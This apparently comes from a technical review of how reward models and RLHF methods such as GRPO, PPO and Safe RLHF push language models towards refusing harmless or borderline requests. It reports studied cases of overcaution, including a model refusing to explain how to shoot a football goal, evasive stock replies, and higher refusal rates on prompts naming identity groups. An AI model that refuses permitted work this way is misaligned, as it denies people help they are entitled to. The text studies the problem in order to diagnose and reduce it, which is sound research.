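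PPO and GRPO reduce this noise by comparing each score with a baseline. PPO uses the value model's prediction, which helps only once the value model has learned to predict low scores on this prompt. GRPO uses the group's average score. Subtracting three points from every reward in the group also lowers that average by three, so the difference between each reward and the average stays the same.

Bradley-Terry training can't determine a constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt, because the loss contains only score differences between answers to the same prompt. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model as many separate Bradley-Terry models, one for each prompt, sharing one network. To find out whether a reward model encourages evasion, a developer therefore has to compare its scores for refusals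 and useful answers to the same prompt.

Developers can fix each prompt's constant if they need to. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), which pulls the two scores in each comparison towards opposite sides of zero. They note that scorers trained on labels for single answers, such as toxicity ratings, don't have the problem. Labellers could also compare answers to different prompts. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the theory allows such comparisons, and they can improve the quality of the labels. Each one would involve both prompts' constants and so fix one relative to the other.

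### Where the constant does matter

A Bradley-Terry score includes an arbitrary constant, which affects any rule that compares the score with a fixed number. Llama 2's training, for example, used a threshold on the safety score to help decide which reward model would score an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability, and that uses such as safety gating need an extra calibration step.

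Combining several reward models raises a similar problem. Suppose one model scores a full answer 1 and a refusal 0, while another scores them 4 and 5. A cautious developer might use the lower score for each response, but that would always be the first model's, so the second model's preference for the refusal would never count. If the second model's scores were ten points lower, its preference would always decide the result. Eisenstein and colleagues introduced their penalty because arbitrary constants in the scores make minimums and medians across models meaningless.

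Developers also use reward models to filter training data, by keeping the highest-scoring answers from a large set of prompts. If a refusal to a sensitive prompt scores 0.5 and a full answer scores −0.5, a filter that keeps everything above 0 will keep only the refusal. The filter would keep both answers if both scores were one point higher, and remove both if they were one point lower, leaving the next model with no example of how to handle that prompt.

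In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much this shared part of the score affects which answers are selected. They took 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and used six open reward models to select the top 30% of all the answers. They then repeated the selection after subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of a separate set of reference answers. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected answers. The average helpfulness of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

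The shared part of the score carried useful information in that experiment, because the raw scores favoured prompts whose answers people had rated more highly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also split a reward model's squared error into two parts, one for the average score of each prompt and one for differences between answers to the same prompt. When they trained 1.7-billion-parameter models without the prompt-average part, the models ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected answers that people rated 0.12 points lower. So the reward model that is best at ranking answers to one prompt may be worse at filtering answers across prompts. The experiment used general helpfulness ratings, so it doesn't measure whether filtering removes useful answers to sensitive prompts.

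The constant can also affect training on whole conversations, where the policy's answer influences the next message it receives. Suppose engaging with a sensitive subject leads the user to ask a follow-up question on which every answer scores three points less than usual, while changing the subject leads to an ordinary question. If training credits the opening reply with later scores, changing the subject gains three points, even if the reward model doesn't give refusals higher scores than other answers to either question. This is a prediction from the arithmetic and hasn't been drawn from an experiment. It doesn't apply if the developer takes the earlier turns from stored conversations and trains only the next answer, because the policy's answers then don't affect which prompts it receives.

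### Why a policy that always refuses is hard to retrain

GRPO learns from differences in reward among the answers sampled for the same prompt. If all eight answers are refusals that score 0.8, each score equals the group's average, so the reward doesn't change the policy. Correcting the scorer so that a full answer would earn 2 makes no difference here, because none of the eight is a full answer.

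At the toy model's 99.4% refusal rate, about 95% of groups of eight answers would contain only refusals. Even with 64 answers per prompt, two-thirds of the groups would. If one of the eight is a full answer and scores higher than the refusals, its signal is about +2.6 and each refusal's is about −0.4, however small the difference in reward. The policy can then change quickly, but it may be a long time before such a group appears. If the scorer gives slightly different scores to differently worded refusals, a group of only refusals does produce a signal, but only about how to phrase a refusal.

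In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that this loss of signal affected between 28% and 45% of training batches. They trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and scored answers only as correct or incorrect, so the rate could be quite different for sensitive prompts.

When all the answers in a group have the same reward, He and colleagues add artificial rewards to the group so that the answers no longer match its average. This raised accuracy in mathematics by four to six percentage points, but it would backfire on identical refusals with a positive score, such as 0.8. The artificial rewards would all be lower, so every refusal would score above average and become more likely. A KL penalty would pull the policy back towards a starting model that refuses less, but He and colleagues trained without one.

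PPO has a related problem. If a policy can only refuse or answer, the slope of the average reward is p(1 − p) times the difference between their rewards, where p is the probability of refusing. At a refusal rate of 99.4%, this slope is about 40 times smaller than at 50%. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that as the spread of rewards among a model's likely answers shrinks, the expected gradient for that prompt shrinks towards zero, even if all those answers are poor. They proved this for plain policy-gradient training and extended it to PPO. They expected it to cause trouble when developers try to reverse an existing behaviour.

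The effect also appeared in practice. In three of seven text-generation datasets, a considerable number of prompts had answers that all received almost the same reward despite being far from the best possible, and reinforcement learning did little to improve them. A short stage of supervised training solved the problem, while raising the learning rate or making the sampling more random did not. On some datasets, written examples for 1% of the prompts allowed reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved with examples for all of them. The experiments used small models (GPT-2 and T5-base) and did not study refusal, but the result suggests that an evasive policy needs some examples of useful answers before a better reward can help it.

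*Constitutional AI* did something similar when Anthropic trained a fresh model on revised, mostly non-evasive answers before it began reinforcement learning.

A more accurate reward model would not necessarily solve the problem either. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. A much less accurate model that spreads its scores further apart can raise true quality faster. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this. The same reward model can also work well for one policy and badly for another, so a corrected reward model might improve a policy that sometimes engages with sensitive prompts but barely change one that is thoroughly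 evasive.

### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

The formula for the optimal policy treats each prompt separately. If the scorer correctly scored a useful answer above a refusal on every borderline prompt, the optimal policy would refuse dangerous requests and answer the rest. But a real policy uses the same network for every prompt, so training it to refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them.

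Kim, Tajwar and colleagues saw this when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason before answering (*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, 2025). A moderation service rated each response for categories such as hate and violence, based on the answer alone and not the prompt. If the highest rating was below 0.1, the answer received the full safety reward of 1. A thoughtful explanation, a flat refusal, an irrelevant remark and a blank answer could therefore all earn full reward. In the toy model, this is the case where a refusal scores as much as the best full answer.

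In early runs that used only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the answers became much shorter. One resulting model, asked how to shoot a goal in football, reasoned that instructions might help someone injure a player. It declined to give any and invited the user to ask about the game's rules, techniques or strategies. Training had never rewarded refusing that question, because it had included no harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues suggest that one refusal for everything may be easier for a policy to learn than a suitable response to each request. The model refused less when they added ordinary requests and requests that only looked dangerous, and scored the responses to these for helpfulness.

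The choice of harmless training prompts matters a great deal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and trained it on harmful prompts mixed with Alpaca, a general collection of everyday instructions. They used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward based on whether each answer was harmful. The model's refusal rate rose from 17% to 98% on hard borderline prompts from the OR-Bench test, and from 10% to 67% on harmless requests written in the same format as a set of harmful ones. It still refused none of the school mathematics problems.

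Xue and colleagues blame what they call refusal triggers, the harmless parts of harmful training prompts. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for instance, also contains harmless wording about opening cabinets and retrieving documents. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from such prompts, then rewrote the results to be less and less like the originals. In a supervised version of the experiment, refusals rose from 4% to 71% on the prompts closest to the originals and from 2% to 45% on the most distant ones. The policy had learned to refuse requests more often the more closely they resembled its harmful training prompts.

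Replacing Alpaca with harmless prompts built from these triggers lowered refusals on the hard borderline set from 98% to 57%, and on the matched harmless set from 67% to 18%. However, it also raised the success rate of attacks on a separate set of harmful requests from 0.3% to 9.7%. Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would have missed evasive answers without those phrases.

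The wording of refusals in training data can also contribute to false refusals, where a model refuses a harmless prompt. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on different responses to the same kind of harmful prompts. Models trained only on explanations of why a request was harmful made fewer false refusals than models whose training responses also opened with a stock refusal. A fixed opening with no safety language also produced more false refusals than explanations alone, so repetition seems to be part of the cause.

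In another experiment, the stock refusal appeared only when a training prompt contained a chosen keyword, as about 51 of the 256 prompts did. The results showed that the link between refusals and particular words also mattered. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites related work by Shi and colleagues, who traced over-refusal to models' attention to harmful-looking words.

The *Refuse without Refusal* experiments trained models on example responses without a reward model, so a policy can become overcautious before a reward model has scored any of its answers. Reinforcement learning then starts from a higher refusal rate, and the formula multiplies the starting odds of refusal. In the toy model with q = 10% and β = 0.2, a model that starts out refusing 5% of the time ends at 19%, while one that starts at 30% ends at 66%.

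## Do reward models prefer refusals when tested directly?

A direct test gives a reward model a prompt with a useful answer and a refusal, and compares their scores. On borderline prompts, the leading open reward models of 2024 usually scored the useful answer higher, but made more mistakes than on dangerous prompts. Small reward models trained only on Anthropic's red-team comparisons scored the refusal higher almost every time.

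### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench, a public test for reward models, includes comparisons of this kind. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. The safety section has 740 items. The better answer is the helpful one in 250 of them, all safe prompts from XSTest, and the refusal in the other 490, which include 154 unsafe prompts from XSTest. If every item counts equally, a reward model that always favours answering scores 34% on this section and one that always favours refusing scores 66%, so an overcautious reward model can still score above chance.

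On XSTest, ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, chose correctly on 100% of the prompts that called for a refusal and 87% of those that called for an answer. UltraRM, which focuses on helpfulness, scored 66% and 95%. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 81% and 42%, so it preferred refusals on most of the prompts that called for an answer. Qwen is a chat model trained with direct preference optimisation, and RewardBench scores such models by comparing an answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under the starting model. The Qwen result therefore describes a finished chat model, not a separate reward model.

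*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) added a control for style. GPT-4o wrote a useful answer to each of 157 safe prompts from XSTest, then wrote refusals under a system prompt that made it overcautious. Each useful answer and refusal came in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. One prompt is about bombing an enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3. The most elaborate useful answer covers air strikes and mortars, while the most elaborate refusal apologises and then gives stock advice about teamwork and respect for other players, so the test covers more than curt refusals.

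The table gives the percentage of pairs that some of these models ranked correctly. The last two rows are for 13-billion-parameter reward models from the Tülu 2.5 project. One was trained on HH-RLHF, the comparisons Anthropic published from its 2022 work, and the other on comparisons from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

| Reward model | Answer due, same style | Answer due, refusal more elaborate | Refusal due, same style |
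|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 90 | 99 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 90 | 81 | 99 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81 | 66 | 98 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 78 | 54 | 98 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, HH-RLHF | 67 | 44 | 90 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, Stack Exchange | 89 | 57 | 49 |

The ten reward models with the best overall results on RM-Bench were all more accurate on harmful prompts, where the correct choice was a refusal, than on safe ones. Averaged over all styles, they scored between 91% and 98% on harmful prompts and between 75% and 93% on safe ones. Part of this gap may come from how Liu and colleagues built the test. An uncensored 8-billion-parameter model wrote the harmful answers, so a reward model could reject some of them for poor writing alone. On the safe prompts, GPT-4o wrote both answers.

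InternLM2-20B-Reward's accuracy was close to chance when the refusal was longer or better formatted than the useful answer, but reached 95% when the useful answer was the more elaborate one. This is a general bias towards elaborate writing, but it could still teach a policy to be evasive, because a long refusal padded with advice would score higher than a short, direct answer.

Training data made a large difference to the two Tülu models. The one trained on HH-RLHF usually recognised when to refuse but made many mistakes on safe prompts. The one trained on Stack Exchange did well on safe prompts but was no better than guessing on harmful ones.

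A reward model with 80% accuracy on safe prompts still scores a refusal above a good answer on the other 20%, so reinforcement learning can train the policy to refuse those prompts.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, doesn't test for overcaution in its safety section. Each of its 450 safety prompts comes with one answer that declines the request and three that comply, and only the refusal counts as correct. Guessing gives 25%, and a scorer that always favours refusing gets 100%. The 21 leading models scored between 88% and 97%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model used as a judge, was at the bottom of that range. It may have missed some dangers or been right to prefer an answer, but we can't tell which from the score.

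Malik and colleagues tried to be conservative about prompts on which users might disagree. In their published example, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the response labeled correct is a refusal that warns of infection and scarring. But a developer could reasonably allow an answer that includes those warnings.

### Reward models trained on only one kind of data

The models in these benchmarks differ in size, design and training data, which makes it hard to say why one favours refusals. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), Tanwar and Atanasova varied the training data under controlled conditions. They took six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the harmless part (the red-team comparisons), or both, using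 three random seeds for each combination, which gave 54 reward models.

The table shows their average accuracy in per cent. The ordinary chat test pairs answers from a strong model with answers from a weaker one. In the trick test, the wrong answer looks good but responds to a slightly different question. Random guessing would score 25% on RewardBench 2 and 50% on the rest.

| Training data | XSTest, refusal due | XSTest, answer due | RewardBench 2 safety | Ordinary chat | Trick questions |
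|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless part | 98.67 | 5.76 | 69.68 | 15.85 | 74.25 |
| Helpful part | 11.51 | 91.36 | 11.09 | 95.61 | 23.47 |
| Both parts | 86.08 | 63.91 | 33.41 | 94.15 | 21.35 |

The harmless-only models scored a refusal above a useful answer on about 94% of the safe prompts, so they had barely learned to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. They still had by far the best results on RewardBench 2's safety section. The helpful-only models usually scored a harmful answer above a refusal, which is worse than chance. Anthropic had found the same kind of result in 2022.

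Reward models trained only for harmlessness seem to have learned to mark down whatever looks helpful. In Tanwar and Atanasova's tests, these models picked the better answer only 16% of the time in ordinary chat, but did well on trick questions, where the wrong answer looks more helpful. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against answers that only look helpful, but marking down all helpful-looking answers would explain both results more simply.

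Training on both kinds of data helped, but the mixed models still favoured refusing on 36% of the safe prompts. Standard accuracy checks can miss this because they don't test borderline prompts separately. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, the largest mixed model scored 73.2%, close to the 74.5% and 73.8% that its counterparts trained on only one kind of data scored on their own data. On XSTest, it was right on 98% of the prompts that called for a refusal but only 68% of those that called for an answer.

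To measure how much the mixed models kept of what the single-purpose models had learned, Tanwar and Atanasova defined a quantity they call retention. Write H, S and M for the sets of test items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models rank correctly. Then

retention = |M ∩ (H ∪ S)| / |H ∪ S|.

The share of items that both the mixed model and at least one single-purpose model got right averaged 0.62 on safety tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests. On XSTest, it was 0.86 for prompts that should be refused and 0.68 for prompts that should be answered.

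Retention can fall below 1 even if the mixed model hasn't lost a skill. Suppose one scorer always favours refusing and another always favours answering. On each XSTest item, one of them is right, although neither can distinguish safe prompts from dangerous ones. The union H ∪ S then covers the whole test, so retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. The actual models came close to this case, so the XSTest retention figures are close to the accuracies in the table.

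### Shared neurons in the mixed models

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the conflict inside the networks. For each reward model, they selected the 10% of neurons (units that each output a number, called an activation) with the highest average activation on the kind of data the model was trained on. They then set those activations to zero, which is called ablation, and repeated the tests.

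In the harmless-only models, ablating the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 27 points on XSTest prompts that called for a refusal and raised it by 27 points on those that called for an answer. In the helpful-only models, it raised accuracy by 16 points on the refusal prompts and lowered it by 21 on the others. The researchers conclude that these neurons promote one objective and often suppress the other. Ablating the same number of random neurons had less effect, so the selected neurons do matter. However, all four changes bring accuracy closer to 50%, which would also happen if ablation simply damaged the scorer.

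The harmless-only version of GPT-2 medium is better evidence. Its accuracy rose from 6% to 71% on the safe prompts and fell from nearly 100% to 39% on the unsafe ones, so its preference for refusing reversed. GPT-2 large hardly changed, so it is hard to generalise from either model.

The helpful-only and harmless-only models relied on many of the same neurons. About 50% of the neurons selected in either model were selected in both, compared with 30% for random selections that took the same number of neurons from each layer. When Tanwar and Atanasova ablated these shared neurons in the mixed models, accuracy fell by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Ablating the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. With an overlap of 50%, the shared group is about twice as large as either objective-specific group, but its effect on the safety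 tests was more than eight times as large.

The shared neurons might carry information required for both objectives, or they might serve each objective differently. To find out, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one network into another. They copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, once from the helpful-only model and once from the harmless-only model, and recorded how accuracy changed. They scored each test +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

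On safety tests the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, so the two objectives seem to compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tests the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, too close to zero to show much. Almost all the evidence for a conflict therefore comes from safety tests on small models trained on a single dataset. Tanwar and Atanasova did not train any policies, so they could not check whether the reward models' errors would make a policy evasive.

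### The replies that crowdworkers preferred

The red-team comparisons help explain why the harmless-only models favoured refusals so strongly. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 preferred replies, a random tenth of those in the harmless part of HH-RLHF. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, which required the assistant to refuse for safety reasons or explain why the subject was harmful. Another 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse.

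The remaining 44.5% were harmless because the assistant did nothing useful. It produced nonsense, repeated the question, asked for more information or said that it didn't understand. A reward model trained on these comparisons can learn to score a reply that shows no understanding as safer than one that engages with the prompt. This may be why Anthropic's finished 2022 assistant told a user who no longer wanted to live that it didn't understand the question.

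Some of the red-team prompts were harmless questions. One worker asked whether time flows only forwards, and another asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Comparisons on these prompts still apply the red-team standard. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves and read each one only once, so the percentages depend on their judgement, but the acceptable share is so small that moderate disagreement would not change the overall result.

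*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) measured what a reward model had learned from the full dataset. It compared two OpenAssistant reward models, an earlier one and a later one trained on the same data plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every conversation for 19 features, such as harmlessness, refusal and eloquence. A regression estimated how much each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same.

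In the earlier model, a harmless reply scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. In the later model it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The later model also rewarded refusal separately from harmlessness. A refusal could therefore earn points both for being harmless and for being a refusal, while a harmless, useful answer would earn only the points for being harmless and any it earned for helpfulness.

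The later model still ranked 26% of the pairs against the human choice, including 8% that the earlier model had ranked in line with it. Noisy labels seem partly responsible. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but on only 34% of those where neither did, so a reward model that matched the labels more closely would not necessarily be a better judge.

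Other preference datasets can also shift the balance between answering and refusing. The chat models Zephyr-7B alpha and beta differ only in how their developers filtered one such dataset. Alpha scored 74% on RewardBench's safety section and beta scored 61%, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to the removal of refusals from the data. A related imbalance affects guard models, which classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe and can also supply a reward. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all the refusals of harmful prompts in two widely used training sets are labelled harmless.

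Chehbouni and colleagues also trained policies on HH-RLHF, using direct preference optimisation on GPT-2 large and two models with nearly 3 billion parameters. All three models are old enough to have had little or no safety training. After training on the helpful part alone, the policies refused about 0.1% of XSTest's safe prompts. After training on both parts, they refused between 16% and 34%. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from at most 1.4% to between 44% and 63%.

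The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from the GPT-2 policy trained on both parts and 0.1% of those from the helpful-only version. Some of the answers from the policy trained on both parts apologised for not understanding the question, much like the failed replies that crowdworkers had preferred. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the figures mix deliberate refusals with apparent confusion, both of which are evasive to a user with a harmless question.

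### Words that name groups of people

Some reward models give very low scores to words for particular groups of people. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

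One 2-billion-parameter model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". Its lowest-scoring answers included "killers", "massacres" and "Hitler", but also "blacks", which scored −9.25 compared with 4.56 for "LOVE". "Pathologist" also scored −9.25, so not every low score reflects a social bias. But across their analyses, the researchers found that reward models systematically marked down references to identity groups, including gay people, Black people and Jews. They suggest this could be an unintended effect of harmlessness training but did not establish the cause. Rankings also differed considerably between models, even those from the same developer.

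A plural noun for a group of people is a strange answer to that question, and some of these nouns appear often in hostile writing. The low scores therefore don't prove that a reward model would penalise the same word in a sensible paragraph. If it did, useful answers about discrimination would be at a disadvantage because, unlike refusals, they usually have to name the group.

A reward model could learn this association from HH-RLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpful part. To test the effect on policies, they put each of 50 identity terms into XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination, making 2,500 prompts. The GPT-2 policy trained on both parts refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared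 with 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

The researchers then removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms and retrained the policies. Refusals of safe prompts fell for almost all the terms. On the original XSTest, the GPT-2 policy refused 23% of safe prompts, down from 34%, but the policy based on another model, Pythia, refused slightly more than before. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell by between 3 and 12 percentage points in all three policies, so the filtering may have made them less cautious in general as well as weakening the link between identity terms and refusal.

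## How do separate helpfulness and safety scorers work under a constraint?

A single preference label combines two judgements, one about helpfulness and one about safety. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one answer is complete and well organised while the other refuses and warns about the law. To pick the better answer, a labeller must decide whether the first answer's danger outweighs its helpfulness, and the label records only the choice. A second labeller could agree about how helpful and how safe each answer is, but weigh helpfulness and safety differently and choose the other answer.

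In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected helpfulness and safety judgements separately and trained a scorer on each. They then trained the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score of its answers below a set level. Llama 2 also had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but its training used a rule to choose which model's score applied to each answer.

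### Two judgements about each answer

The labellers first marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violations and animal abuse. The labellers then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the serial-killer example, the complete answer ranks first for helpfulness and the refusal first for harmlessness.

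Dai and colleagues report that when labellers judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. In quality checks, the researchers agreed with the separate labels at least 90% of the time, but with the overall preferences less than 80% of the time. Other researchers have since trained models on the project's released data, known as PKU-SafeRLHF.

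Separate labels keep labellers' caution out of the helpfulness scorer, but they can still teach the safety scorer to favour evasion. One of the 14 harm categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics", which the guidelines describe as discussions of divisive topics or political ideologies. A labeller who applied that literally would mark a fair summary of the abortion debate as unsafe and a refusal as safe in every category.

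### A safety score with a meaningful zero

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The safety scorer is called the cost model, because its output C(x, y) is higher for more harmful answers. Write y₁ for the more harmful answer in a pair and y₂ for the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for an answer that labellers marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The loss is

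−log σ( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ · C(x, y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ · C(x, y₂) ).

The ranking term pushes the cost of y₁ above that of y₂. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below zero.

Rankings alone would leave an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. The safety labels fix that constant, which gives a limit on the cost a definite meaning. Zero becomes the boundary between safe and unsafe, and a cost of −3 corresponds to a predicted 95% chance that a labeller would mark the answer safe. The rankings also help, since harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost.

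### How the multiplier rises and falls

Ideally every answer would have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every answer a policy might give. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where R is the reward model's score, E means the average over prompts and the policy's answers, and d sets how strict the limit is. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints, turns this into

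min over the policy, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R] + λ( E[C] + d ).

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and it acts as an adjustable price on harm. Training alternates between two steps. One improves the policy on the combined score (R − λC)/(1 + λ), where the division stops the updates from growing as λ grows. The other changes the price:

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · ( E[C] + d ),

where α is a step size and E[C] is a moving average of recent costs. If answers cost too much, the bracket is positive and λ rises. If they meet the limit with room to spare, λ falls, although it never reaches zero.

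The following example uses invented numbers. A sensitive prompt has three possible answers: a detailed one (reward 3, cost 2), a careful one that leaves out the dangerous part (reward 2, cost −1), and a refusal (reward 0, cost −2). The limit is 0, α is 0.5, and λ starts at 1. The last three columns give each answer's combined score after the update.

| Step | Recent average cost | λ after the step | Detailed answer | Careful answer | Refusal |
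|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Update 1 | 1.0 | 1.65 | −0.11 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Update 2 | 0.4 | 2.29 | −0.48 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| Update 3 | −0.8 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.96 |

In the first update, ln λ rises by 0.5 × 1 × 1.0, so λ becomes e^0.5, or 1.65. The policy changes gradually, so its average cost is still above the limit at the second update, and λ rises again, to 2.29. The refusal now scores higher than the careful answer. Once the average cost has dropped to −0.8, λ falls and the careful answer scores higher again.

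The careful answer scores highest for any λ between one third and 2. Above 2, the refusal scores highest because its cost is one point lower, even though both answers are safe. If λ stays too high for long, the policy can learn to refuse. Dai and colleagues used step sizes of 0.01 to 0.04, which change λ far more slowly than in the table. They set the limit at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two. None of the three invented answers meets a limit of −3, so λ would keep rising unless easy prompts with very low costs brought the average cost down.

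### Three rounds with Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. In each of three rounds, they collected labels for the current model's answers, trained both scorers and ran PPO. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers. They called the resulting policies Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

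Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges rated Beaver-v3 364 Elo points above Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, while GPT-4 put the gaps at 245 and 268. The human ratings correspond to judges finding Beaver-v3's answer more helpful about 89% of the time and more harmless about 80% of the time.

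The researchers also trained policies on R − νC with seven fixed weights ν, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the improvements were still smaller than those from Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluation. The researchers tested only these two weights between 0.5 and 5, so a better-chosen fixed weight might have done as well. In another test, they relabelled the first-round answers with one overall preference and ran ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels.

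None of these tests measured over-refusal. The evaluation prompts came from the 14 harm categories, open datasets and the researchers' own attacks, with no separate set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The large gain in helpfulness makes it unlikely that Beaver-v3 refuses most prompts, but it could still refuse many borderline ones.

Some published examples look evasive. When researchers asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed several, which the researchers classed as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 said it could not explain the advantages and argued against restrictions, which would not help a student preparing for a debate. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v3 refused and suggested mental health professionals and a crisis centre. Anthropic's first assistants had learned to give the same kind of stock advice.

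*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the released Beaver models to score helpfulness and harm, so any preference for refusals in the cost model would also affect experiments like this one.

### What an average cost can hide

A policy can meet a limit on average cost while giving unsafe answers to some prompts. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0, but the second answer is unsafe.

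One test started with a model whose average safety score already met the constraint, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. After further training under this constraint on the average, the model was still highly prone to unsafe answers. Training that penalised each unsafe answer reduced them.

Constraining the average cost also encourages excess caution. In the invented example, the careful answer is already safe, but a refusal's cost is one point lower, which lowers the average and allows a harmful answer to another prompt. Peng and colleagues replace each cost with max(C, 0), so that all safe answers have zero cost. The careful answer would then score two points higher than the refusal at any λ.

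This change makes the cost model's false alarms more damaging. If the cost model wrongly gave the careful answer a cost of 1, the refusal would score higher whenever λ exceeded 2. The usual update could also never lower λ, because the average cost can't be negative when no individual cost is. A few persistent false alarms would keep raising λ until the policy refused those prompts.

Researchers disagree about whether to constrain every answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies the cut-off at zero to the average cost, with a fixed penalty weight, and argues that limits on individual answers would make training brittle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical test after training to check whether the average is within the limit. Neither method prevents safety compensation. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead constrains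 each training example, and adds a constraint against refusing safe prompts. Its model had a refusal rate of 99.8% in the safety tests, but won only 45% of comparisons with the base model on general instructions.

### Limits that stop overoptimisation

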